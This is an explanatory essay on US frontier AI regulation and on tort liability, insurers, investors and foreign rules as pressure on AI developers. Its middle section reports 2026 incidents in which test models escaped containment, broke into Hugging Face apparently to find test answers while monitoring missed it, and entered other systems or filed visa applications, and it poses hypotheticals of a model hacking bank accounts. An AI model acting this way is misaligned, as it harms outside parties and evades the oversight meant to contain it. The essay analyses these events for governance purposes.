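# Lawsuits, Insurers, Investors and Foreign Regulators as Pressure on AI Developers When Domestic Lawmakers Hold Back

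## The law that governs frontier AI developers in the United States

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Their models may pose catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass deaths, or damage too large for any company to pay for. California's statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on the safety of frontier models, though several bills are pending in Congress.

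Developers have a fairly well-known set of ways to lower the chance of catastrophe. Seven of them recur in state laws, company pledges and arguments about what went wrong after an accident:

- Dangerous-capability tests: staff check whether a new model can break into a computer network before any customer can use it.
- Containment: the developer runs such a test on machines that have no route to the open internet.
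- Protection of model weights: the developer encrypts the file of learned numbers that makes up a model, since anyone who copies the file has the model.
- Monitoring: software reads the log of an AI agent's actions and alerts an engineer when the agent tries to log in to a stranger's account.
- Incident reports: the company tells a state emergency office that a model got out of its control.
- Outside review: an auditor from another firm checks that the alarms go off when they should.
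- Delaying a release: the company holds back a finished model for a month because its safeguards failed a test.

Each of these catastrophic-risk practices takes money or time, or causes embarrassment, and a rival can skip it, which is the usual argument for making such practices compulsory.

### What the states require

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services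 its assessments of catastrophic risk (or a summary of them, according to the bill digest at CalMatters), and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

Of SB 53's requirements, the framework comes closest to the seven practices. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), says it must cover the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the company's response to critical safety incidents. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the most extensive duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days.

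New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 while complaining that the text lacked "adequate specificity", and she signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. Once the Act is in force, large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, which Davis Polk (2026) lists among the Act's most significant obligations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), has authority to write further rules and could matter more over time.

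The fines under the New York and California laws are small. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, while California's cap is $1 million per violation. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and the leading developers are far larger. The laws probably have more effect through publicity, because once a developer has put its safety procedures in writing, employees, journalists and opposing lawyers can compare them with what the company did.

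### The sense in which lawmakers have held back

American AI companies are subject to the same laws on injuries, contracts, fraud and computer crime as anyone else, and two large states have passed laws specifically on frontier models. But Congress has not required any developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, contain it, monitor it, report an accident with it or delay it, and has not given any federal agency the job of deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. The two states addressed part of this gap, but they scaled back their bills and settled on disclosure requirements with modest fines.

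Even the state laws are under challenge. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they find too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some of those laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

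The White House has also expressed reluctance to regulate. When the administration announced its agreement with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The administration's actions that year were less consistent with this preference.

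### What the executive did without a statute

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which covers advanced AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may, but need not, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless regards it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected to how much companies can still release under the order, according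 to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The benchmark is also narrow because it measures cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or loss of control. The administration had completed the voluntary framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

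On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) records that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. This was presumably because an online service cannot easily sort its users by nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement by letter on 30 June, after what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts as an 18-day standoff, and access began to return on 1 July.

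Anthropic got its models back on the market by negotiating. It agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (quoted in Bove, 2026), which could cover a good deal besides safety. The episode shows that the executive can take a frontier model off the market at once without an AI statute, and can put it back by letter on terms settled privately with the company. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's stated view that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process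 set out in statute.

The third measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page promise signed on 29 September by Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists under SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord created no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

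On 3 December the companies agreed dates. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have board committees meet by that day to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet the December requirement to hire an auditor by signing an engagement letter, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish its work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

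The accord deals mostly with monitoring and outside review, so its content is closer to the catastrophic-risk practices than anything else Washington has produced. Its weakness is that a company breaks no law by missing a deadline. Since June, however, developers have had some reason to take even a polite request from this administration seriously.

### The summer 2026 incidents

The accord's signatories promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This had already happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The dates below come from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, except the date of the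 first contact between the companies, which comes from ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

| July 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | OpenAI's models begin the attack |
| 13 | The attack ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 18–19 | OpenAI staff begin to see signs that an agent had left the test environment |
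| About 20 | The two companies make official contact |
| 21 | OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline |
| 28 | OpenAI adds seven bullet points to its earlier statement |

Detection is the worst part of the story. According to Reuters' sources, whom both accounts cite, OpenAI did not know what had happened until Hugging Face published its post on 16 July, a week after the attack began and three days after it stopped. By then the models had taken about 17,600 actions, most of them fruitless, which is a lot for a monitoring system to miss. OpenAI had also run the evaluation without the restrictions that normally keep its models from high-risk hacking.

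OpenAI released details gradually. It named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described another as an internal-only prototype, which it has since deactivated and encrypted. It said that its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services, but did not name the services. At the end of July it had still not said when it first realised its models were to blame. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail and more visibility into how AI companies use their own systems internally, and that the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman asked for a full transcript. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, but set no date.

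By September, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino gives that count but doesn't say when the intrusions happened or how long Anthropic took to notice them. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the State Department said in October that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, which prompted the administration's new AI task force to take its first action, instructing companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At their first official meeting, days later, they discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts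 work with a 120-day clock*.

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test case because it was serious, involved a leading developer, and exposed failures in containment, monitoring and reporting. Most of the law described above did not cover it. The June order concerns models being prepared for release, and one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which fits a criminal better than a company whose test went wrong. California's law was in force and covers internal use, but neither company disclosed anything close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its 15-day reporting deadline also does little when the developer has not noticed the incident.

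Without a new statute from Congress, a stronger reason for OpenAI to contain that test properly or watch it more closely before 9 July would have had to come from a substitute pressure, a cost or duty that somebody else imposes. Victims can sue, insurers can set conditions before they agree to cover a developer's losses, and investors can make demands of the companies they finance. Foreign governments can also apply their own rules to American models, above all the European Union, which began enforcing its rules for the most capable models in August 2026, within weeks of the break-in.

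## What a pressure must do to stand in for legislation

A statute could have ordered OpenAI to cut its hacking test off from the internet. Lawsuits, insurance conditions and investors' demands work less directly. They change what carelessness costs, and the company then decides what to do about it. Even a foreign regulator's order leaves an American developer the option of withdrawing from that market. The case for relying on such pressures rests on four premises:

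1. Developers change their conduct when its expected cost changes.
2. The pressure creates a cost that is large enough, and likely enough, to outweigh the price of safety work.
3. The cost depends on catastrophic-risk practices, so that a developer with good containment or monitoring pays less than one without.
4. The pressure persists when politics shifts.

A pressure must meet all four conditions to stand in for legislation. For example, a developer that fears lawsuits may still leave its test machines online if doing so is unlikely to decide any lawsuit.

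Even a pressure that meets all four conditions may not replace a statute. A substitute does what a statute would do if there were one, and a stopgap is a substitute that its supporters want only until the legislature acts. A complement makes an existing statute work better, as when a court treats the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) applied these distinctions to tort law, which lets injured people sue over civil wrongs, and concluded that it could serve as a stopgap before regulation and a complement afterwards, but not as an adequate substitute. Courts are slow, victims struggle to prove what caused their losses, and a company cannot pay out more than it has.

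### Whether liability changes conduct

Most research on whether outside costs make people more careful concerns tort law. When the law professor Gary Schwartz reviewed it in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994), economists tended to assume that liability deterred carelessness, and their critics tended to deny it. Schwartz separated a strong claim from a moderate one. The strong claim is that liability deters as thoroughly as economic models predict, so hardly anyone is negligent. The moderate claim is that it prevents a significant amount of harm, but much less than the models predict.

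Schwartz rejected the strong claim because so much negligence remained. One extrapolation from New York hospital records put deaths from medical negligence at 75,000 a year across the United States, despite malpractice suits. But researchers using the same data estimated that negligent injuries to patients were about 30 per cent rarer than they would have been without liability. When Quebec abolished lawsuits over car-accident injuries, fatal accidents rose by about 7 per cent on one estimate and 10 per cent on another, though changes in insurance pricing explain at least part of the increase.

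The evidence on manufacturers was weaker. In a survey of 232 large American corporations, about 32 per cent said product liability had led them to make a product's design safer, and about 37 per cent said it had led them to improve a product's labelling. But managers have an obvious reason to give a flattering answer, and changing a label costs little. In a RAND study based on interviews with nine large manufacturers, liability seems to have significantly influenced safer design at only one. Schwartz still accepted the moderate claim, which seems fair on the evidence he had.

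Later work casts more doubt on whether liability deters. *Does Tort Deter?* (Van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) compared earlier research reviews and found the evidence inconclusive in every field but one, the liability of company directors and officers to shareholders. On no-fault car insurance, which replaces some or all lawsuits with direct payments to victims, six studies found between 2 and 15 per cent more fatal accidents and five found no effect. The paper also described eight studies of laws that cap compensation for pain and other non-financial losses in malpractice cases. If liability deters, care should get worse after a cap. Six of the eight studies found no change, and the other two found some improvement.

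Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found instead that preventable injuries and complications in hospitals became more common in five states that adopted caps on malpractice damages. Medical Xpress (2022) puts the increase at 16 per cent, a figure it attributes to the most detailed research on the question. But *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, which used national hospital records from 1979 to 2005, credits the liability system with "at most a modest role" in raising quality.

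Schwartz found no programme of direct public regulation covering doctors' mistakes, so malpractice suits were working roughly as a substitute. Traffic codes already forbid most negligent driving, so evidence about drivers mostly shows how lawsuits work alongside regulation. The medical evidence is therefore more relevant here, and it is a little discouraging that the results are so mixed. One likely reason is that only 2 or 3 per cent of the victims of negligent medical errors ever file a claim, a figure that van Rooij and Brownlee cite. They also point out that in research on crime, the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

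Studies of companies point more consistently towards deterrence. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions at the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent, apparently because the firms invested less in pollution controls, not because they produced more. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets, which made it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy. After the rule took effect, small drillers' environmental records improved substantially, and they also produced less.

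Seven studies in van Rooij and Brownlee's survey also found that directors and officers insured against shareholder suits took more risks, for example by overpaying for other companies. A frontier developer resembles their firms more than it resembles a surgeon or a motorist, because it employs lawyers and accountants to work out what a risk will cost.

So developers probably do respond to expected costs, at least somewhat. This evidence is weaker for catastrophic risk, because pollution and botched operations happen often enough for a company to learn from its own claims what carelessness costs, while nobody has a claims history for an AI catastrophe.

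### How large and how likely the cost must be

A company that cares only about profit will take a precaution if

*p* × (*L* + *R*) > *C*

where *p* is the chance that someone catches the company and makes it pay, *L* is the legal bill, *R* is the business it loses through a damaged reputation, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. All the sums are in present values, so a bill that arrives in 30 years counts for much less than one due tomorrow.

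Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, estimated these numbers for a real decision. DuPont used the toxic chemical PFOA to make Teflon, and in 1984 it learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water near its West Virginia plant. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in present value. Between 1997 and 2017, DuPont paid about $1.1 billion in known settlements, fines and related commitments, which is roughly $100 million when discounted to 1984 at 9.8 per cent a year. Leaving reputation aside, the incinerator was worth building only if DuPont's managers put the chance of having to pay above about 19 per cent.

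They had good reason to think it was lower, because environmental enforcement was weak and the public knew almost nothing about PFOA. DuPont did not build the incinerator, and it more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales conservatively estimated the harm to people's health at $369 million in 1984 dollars, nearly 20 times the cost of preventing much of it.

Delay was a large part of the problem in this case, because it cut a billion-dollar cost to a tenth of its size. AI accidents may come to light faster than cancers do, but courts can still take years to reach a judgment. A developer competing for next year's customers may give little weight to a verdict in 2033.

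### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors for deciding when the threat of having to pay for harm afterwards is enough and when the state should prescribe precautions in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether it may escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, while the other two factors favour regulation.

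**Knowledge.** When a company understands its own risks better than officials do, it makes sense to let it choose its precautions and make it pay for any harm. Frontier developers fit this description better than most companies, since they build the models and see them months before anyone else. But their knowledge has gaps. OpenAI did not know its models had broken into Hugging Face until Hugging Face published a post about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a company responds to liability according to what it believes about its own risk. The developers most eager to release models may be those that are wrongly confident in them.

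**Ability to pay.** A large developer could compensate another company for a break-in. A catastrophe, in the sense used here, would cost more than the developer could pay, so the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent against the worst harms. Akey and Appel found the same weakness on a smaller scale. The extra pollution in their study came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries.

A victim has to know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone who developed it. If OpenAI had kept quiet in July, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue.

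Lawsuits are expensive, but relying on them can cost less than regulation because they arise only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check the careful as well as the careless. This is a strong argument against assigning an inspector to every driver. It is much weaker for an industry with as few companies to inspect as frontier AI, where six signed the White House accord. Inspectors who understood frontier models would be expensive to hire, but the country would not need many of them.

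For a frontier developer, the two factors that favour regulation apply fully, while the two that favour liability apply less than usual. Shavell thought that activities with major hazards to health or the environment called for direct regulation. His *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) showed that using regulation and liability together is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak when injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

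This leaves liability a limited role. It should work best on medium-sized accidents, which are big enough for a victim to notice and trace but small enough for the developer to pay for. The break-in at Hugging Face was roughly that size. Poor containment can let a model out to do either minor or enormous damage, so a company that tightens its containment to avoid minor damage also gets some protection against enormous damage.

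### How an outside cost reaches a decision

An outside cost passes through several parts of a company before it affects a decision. The general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) estimates the exposure, the finance department decides whose budget will cover it, and the executives or the board weigh it against a launch date. The safety staff usually know most about the danger, but they may have no power to stop anything. An outside cost can help them by putting their worry in financial terms, which the rest of the company already takes seriously.

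Schwartz saw this when he interviewed risk managers, the employees whose job is to prevent accidents and handle claims. They told him they cared about preventing accidents for its own sake, but that liability was essential for persuading colleagues to accept their proposals. At one supermarket chain, senior managers often turned down safety measures whose only visible benefit was customer goodwill, but usually approved a measure when the risk manager could show it would have prevented a recent claim. The chain also charged each claim to the store where the accident happened, and the store manager's bonus depended on that store's profit.

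A verdict can settle a long-running argument. Local property owners and the city of Santa Monica had long urged California's transport department to separate opposing traffic on a dangerous stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway. In 1983 a jury awarded $2.1 million to the widow of a driver killed there in a head-on crash, and days later the department announced a 1,200-foot barrier. In December 1993 a jury awarded $78 million against Domino's Pizza over a collision four years earlier. The company then dropped its promise of delivery within 30 minutes and acknowledged that the verdict had influenced the decision.

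Liability can also push specialists to write better rules for themselves. Doctors at Harvard-affiliated hospitals designed a system for monitoring patients under anaesthetic, largely because of the threat of lawsuits. The hospitals adopted it in 1985 and anaesthetic accidents fell sharply. The following year the national society of anaesthesiologists issued guidelines of its own. Of these cases, this is the closest to what one would want from AI developers, because the doctors responded with a monitoring practice that spread beyond their own hospitals.

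DuPont kept using PFOA even though its lawyers and doctors saw the danger. In May 1984, the heads of nine business units met with the company's chief toxicologist and other legal and scientific staff. The business heads understood that the legal and medical departments wanted to stop using PFOA, but they worried about losing a very profitable product, and nobody at the meeting was likely to face a bill for decades. A memo on the meeting left out key findings and recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard. According to Shapira and Zingales, most of the board belonged to an incentive plan whose maximum payout depended on the company's earnings.

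The supermarket's risk manager could point to a recent claim and a specific measure that would have prevented it, while DuPont's lawyers had only a forecast. A safety team that asks for two more weeks to isolate a test network will be in much the same position as those lawyers, unless the company or one of its rivals has recently faced a claim over a model that escaped.

Worse, legal worry can lead companies to avoid keeping records of risks. An in-house lawyer at DuPont ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. Van der Merwe and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, because a developer that tests for a dangerous capability and records the results may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. Poorly targeted pressure could therefore reduce testing. They suggest that legislatures could fix this by requiring the tests or counting them in the developer's favour, but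 either fix would require new legislation, which is what is missing.

### Safety relevance and durability

Two questions apply to any pressure, however strong it is. The first is its safety relevance, or how far it rewards practices that address catastrophic risk rather than something else. The test is whether a developer's costs or sales change when it changes one practice and keeps everything else the same. The answer can differ between practices. A lawsuit over a chatbot's advice, for example, might reward closer monitoring of conversations but not better protection of model weights against theft.

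Durability depends on who can end the pressure and how quickly. Commerce Secretary Lutnick ended the licence requirement on Anthropic's models by letter after 18 days. A plaintiff can end a lawsuit by settling it. Tort law as a whole is harder to remove because each of the 50 states has its own rules, and van der Merwe and colleagues think this makes it less vulnerable to lobbying than a single agency. Lobbying can still weaken it, as when industries and professions persuaded many legislatures to cap damages.

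A pressure can be strong and durable but have almost no relevance to safety. Suppose the courts let every restaurant in the country collect $1,000 whenever a chatbot gave the wrong opening hours, and appeals courts upheld the rule year after year. Developers would owe billions and would immediately buy an accurate database of opening hours. But the amount they owed would not depend on whether they ran their hacking tests on machines connected to the internet. The rule might even do harm if the money came out of the safety budget. Copyright suits are the nearest real equivalent.

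The chief buyer at a large federal department could refuse to renew a $3 billion contract until an outside team has tried and failed to get a model out of the developer's test environment. This would directly reward containment and outside review, and the contract is large enough to matter to the developer's board. But the buyer could drop the condition in an email, and so could a successor or a cabinet secretary lobbied by the developer's chief executive. A company that expects the condition to be dropped will hire testers for three months and put off anything more expensive.

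Some of the work might still outlast the condition. Once engineers have moved the tests to an isolated network, they have little reason to move them back. Practices that cost money every month, such as paying people to review the logs of AI agents, would be much easier to cut.

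## How a tort claim against an AI developer works

Tort law needs no new statute to reach AI developers. Judges built most of it case by case, and it gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove five things:

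1. Duty: the developer owed the plaintiff reasonable care.
2. Breach: the developer took less care than that.
3. Factual cause: the harm would not have happened otherwise.
4. Foreseeability: a sensible developer could have expected harm of this kind.
5. Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss that the law recognises.

A plaintiff who fails to prove one of the elements loses the case. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates which elements a developer would contest, supposing that Hugging Face sued OpenAI over it.

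### The five steps

Duty is simple to establish when someone is hurt or property is damaged, because a developer owes care to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including strangers who never agreed to its terms of service. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a sales agent built on a carelessly made model defrauds a customer, who has no claim against the developer under existing negligence doctrine. Similarly, if Hugging Face's main loss was the time its engineers spent investigating, OpenAI could argue that this was a financial loss it had no duty to prevent. This limit is serious because an AI agent that gets loose on the internet is more likely to cost people money than to injure them. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be torts or crimes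 if a person did them.

On breach, the jury asks what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. It considers how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguards were, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the loss it would cause. This looks like a profit-seeking company's own calculation, but *P* is the chance of harm, whether or not anyone catches the company, and *L* is everything the victims lose. DuPont's incinerator was probably a poor investment on the company's calculation and plainly required on Hand's.

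Cutting a test machine off from the internet is easy, so Hugging Face would have a good argument that OpenAI breached its duty of care. OpenAI might answer that a realistic hacking test needs some network access. An outsider would struggle to judge that answer without seeing how OpenAI had set up the test. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a deliberate tort or crime, the case should go to the jury even if the plaintiff has no other evidence of carelessness.

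Factual cause would be easy for Hugging Face to prove, because OpenAI has admitted that its models were responsible. It is much harder to prove when a person's decision comes between the model and the harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

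A developer's own warnings can make it harder to argue that an injury was unforeseeable. A company that tests its models for hacking ability can hardly claim that it did not foresee one hacking someone. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. A 2025 California law, which Ramakrishnan cites, stops defendants from using a related argument, that the AI acted autonomously, to escape civil liability.

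The last requirement, damage, rules out claims over near misses. If a model escapes from a test and causes no harm, nobody can sue for negligence, even though the same lapse might have been disastrous with a more capable model. Harm to society at large, such as election interference, is also hard to sue over because it rarely involves injury or property loss to a particular person.

### When someone else misuses the model

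Van der Merwe and colleagues set out three hypothetical cases. The first involves careless development. Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm to test its abilities, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The second involves autonomous misbehaviour. A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The third involves intentional misuse. A company releases a model without checking how criminals might use it or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that he could not have built otherwise.

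They think the developer could plausibly be liable in all three cases, but each is harder for the plaintiff than the one before. Careless development, which closely resembles what happened in July 2026, involves only the developer. With autonomous misbehaviour, the two sides would argue over whether the developer should have expected the model to pursue an innocent goal in that way.

When someone intentionally misuses a model to cause harm, the developer will argue that the criminal is to blame. Courts used to accept this argument more readily. The modern trend is to treat a third party's misuse as an "intervening cause" that breaks the chain of liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Public warnings from AI researchers and from the companies themselves make many kinds of misuse foreseeable. The developer can still dispute factual cause by arguing that the criminal would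 have caused the same harm with a search engine or a rival's model.

Even foreseeable misuse does not always lead to liability. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability, reasoning that such suits would be bad for society or hard to administer. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns. The issue arises in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

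Developers that took precautions also have a fairness argument. Jess Miers, quoted in Reason, finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when it put reasonable safeguards in place and the user deliberately bypassed them. A rule protecting such companies would still reward safeguards, since a company without any could not use it.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Plaintiffs usually make several kinds of claim at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges both strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. A jury deciding a negligence claim judges whether the company's conduct was reasonably careful. Under strict product liability it judges the product instead, and the company must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care.

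Courts use two tests for a defective design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs in *Raine* rely on the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary customer would expect. Under the other test, courts compare the design's risks with its usefulness and usually ask whether a safer alternative was practical. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that the Third Restatement, an influential 1998 guide for judges, adopted the second test, which makes a "strict" design claim much like negligence. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that the maker did not tell users about a danger.

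The strictest rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Few companies train frontier models, and the risks may be enormous, so van der Merwe and colleagues think the label could conceivably apply. But courts rarely add to the list, and they seldom apply the rule to a dangerous object after it has left the maker's control. Ramakrishnan opposes extending the rule to AI because developers would pay for all the harm while other people got most of the benefit, which might lead developers to hold back useful capabilities.

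| Kind of claim | What the plaintiff must show | Would it cover a model that escapes from an internal test? | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The developer took less than reasonable care | Yes | Proving what reasonable care required |
| Product liability | The product had an unsafe design or an inadequate warning | Probably not, since the developer sold nothing | The court must treat the model as a product |
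| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity belongs to a small, especially risky class | Possibly | Courts rarely extend the class |

Product liability has a serious gap in its coverage of catastrophic risk. Ramakrishnan notes that it does not cover harm from a developer's internal use of a model, from stolen weights or from many open-source releases, because these involve no commercial sale. Claims over failures to contain a model or protect its weights therefore rest mainly on negligence law, whether or not courts classify chatbots as products.

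### Whether a chatbot is a product

In the leading ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (21 May 2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in a wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* interprets the ruling to mean that the app was a product so long as the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas or expressions it contained. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* is more cautious and treats product status as still open. The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give a ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

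*Garcia* applied judges' reasoning from social media lawsuits to a chatbot, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). *Garcia* does not bind other courts, and Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, an argument that would be decisive if a court accepted it, according to National Law Review. It would be decisive only for the product claims, because negligence applies to services too. In May 2026, Google also argued in another suicide case that product liability does not suit a chatbot's constantly changing outputs (*Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, Mealey's, 2026).

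### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user defames a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its output may not count as information that somebody else provided. According to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI did not raise the defence in *Garcia*.

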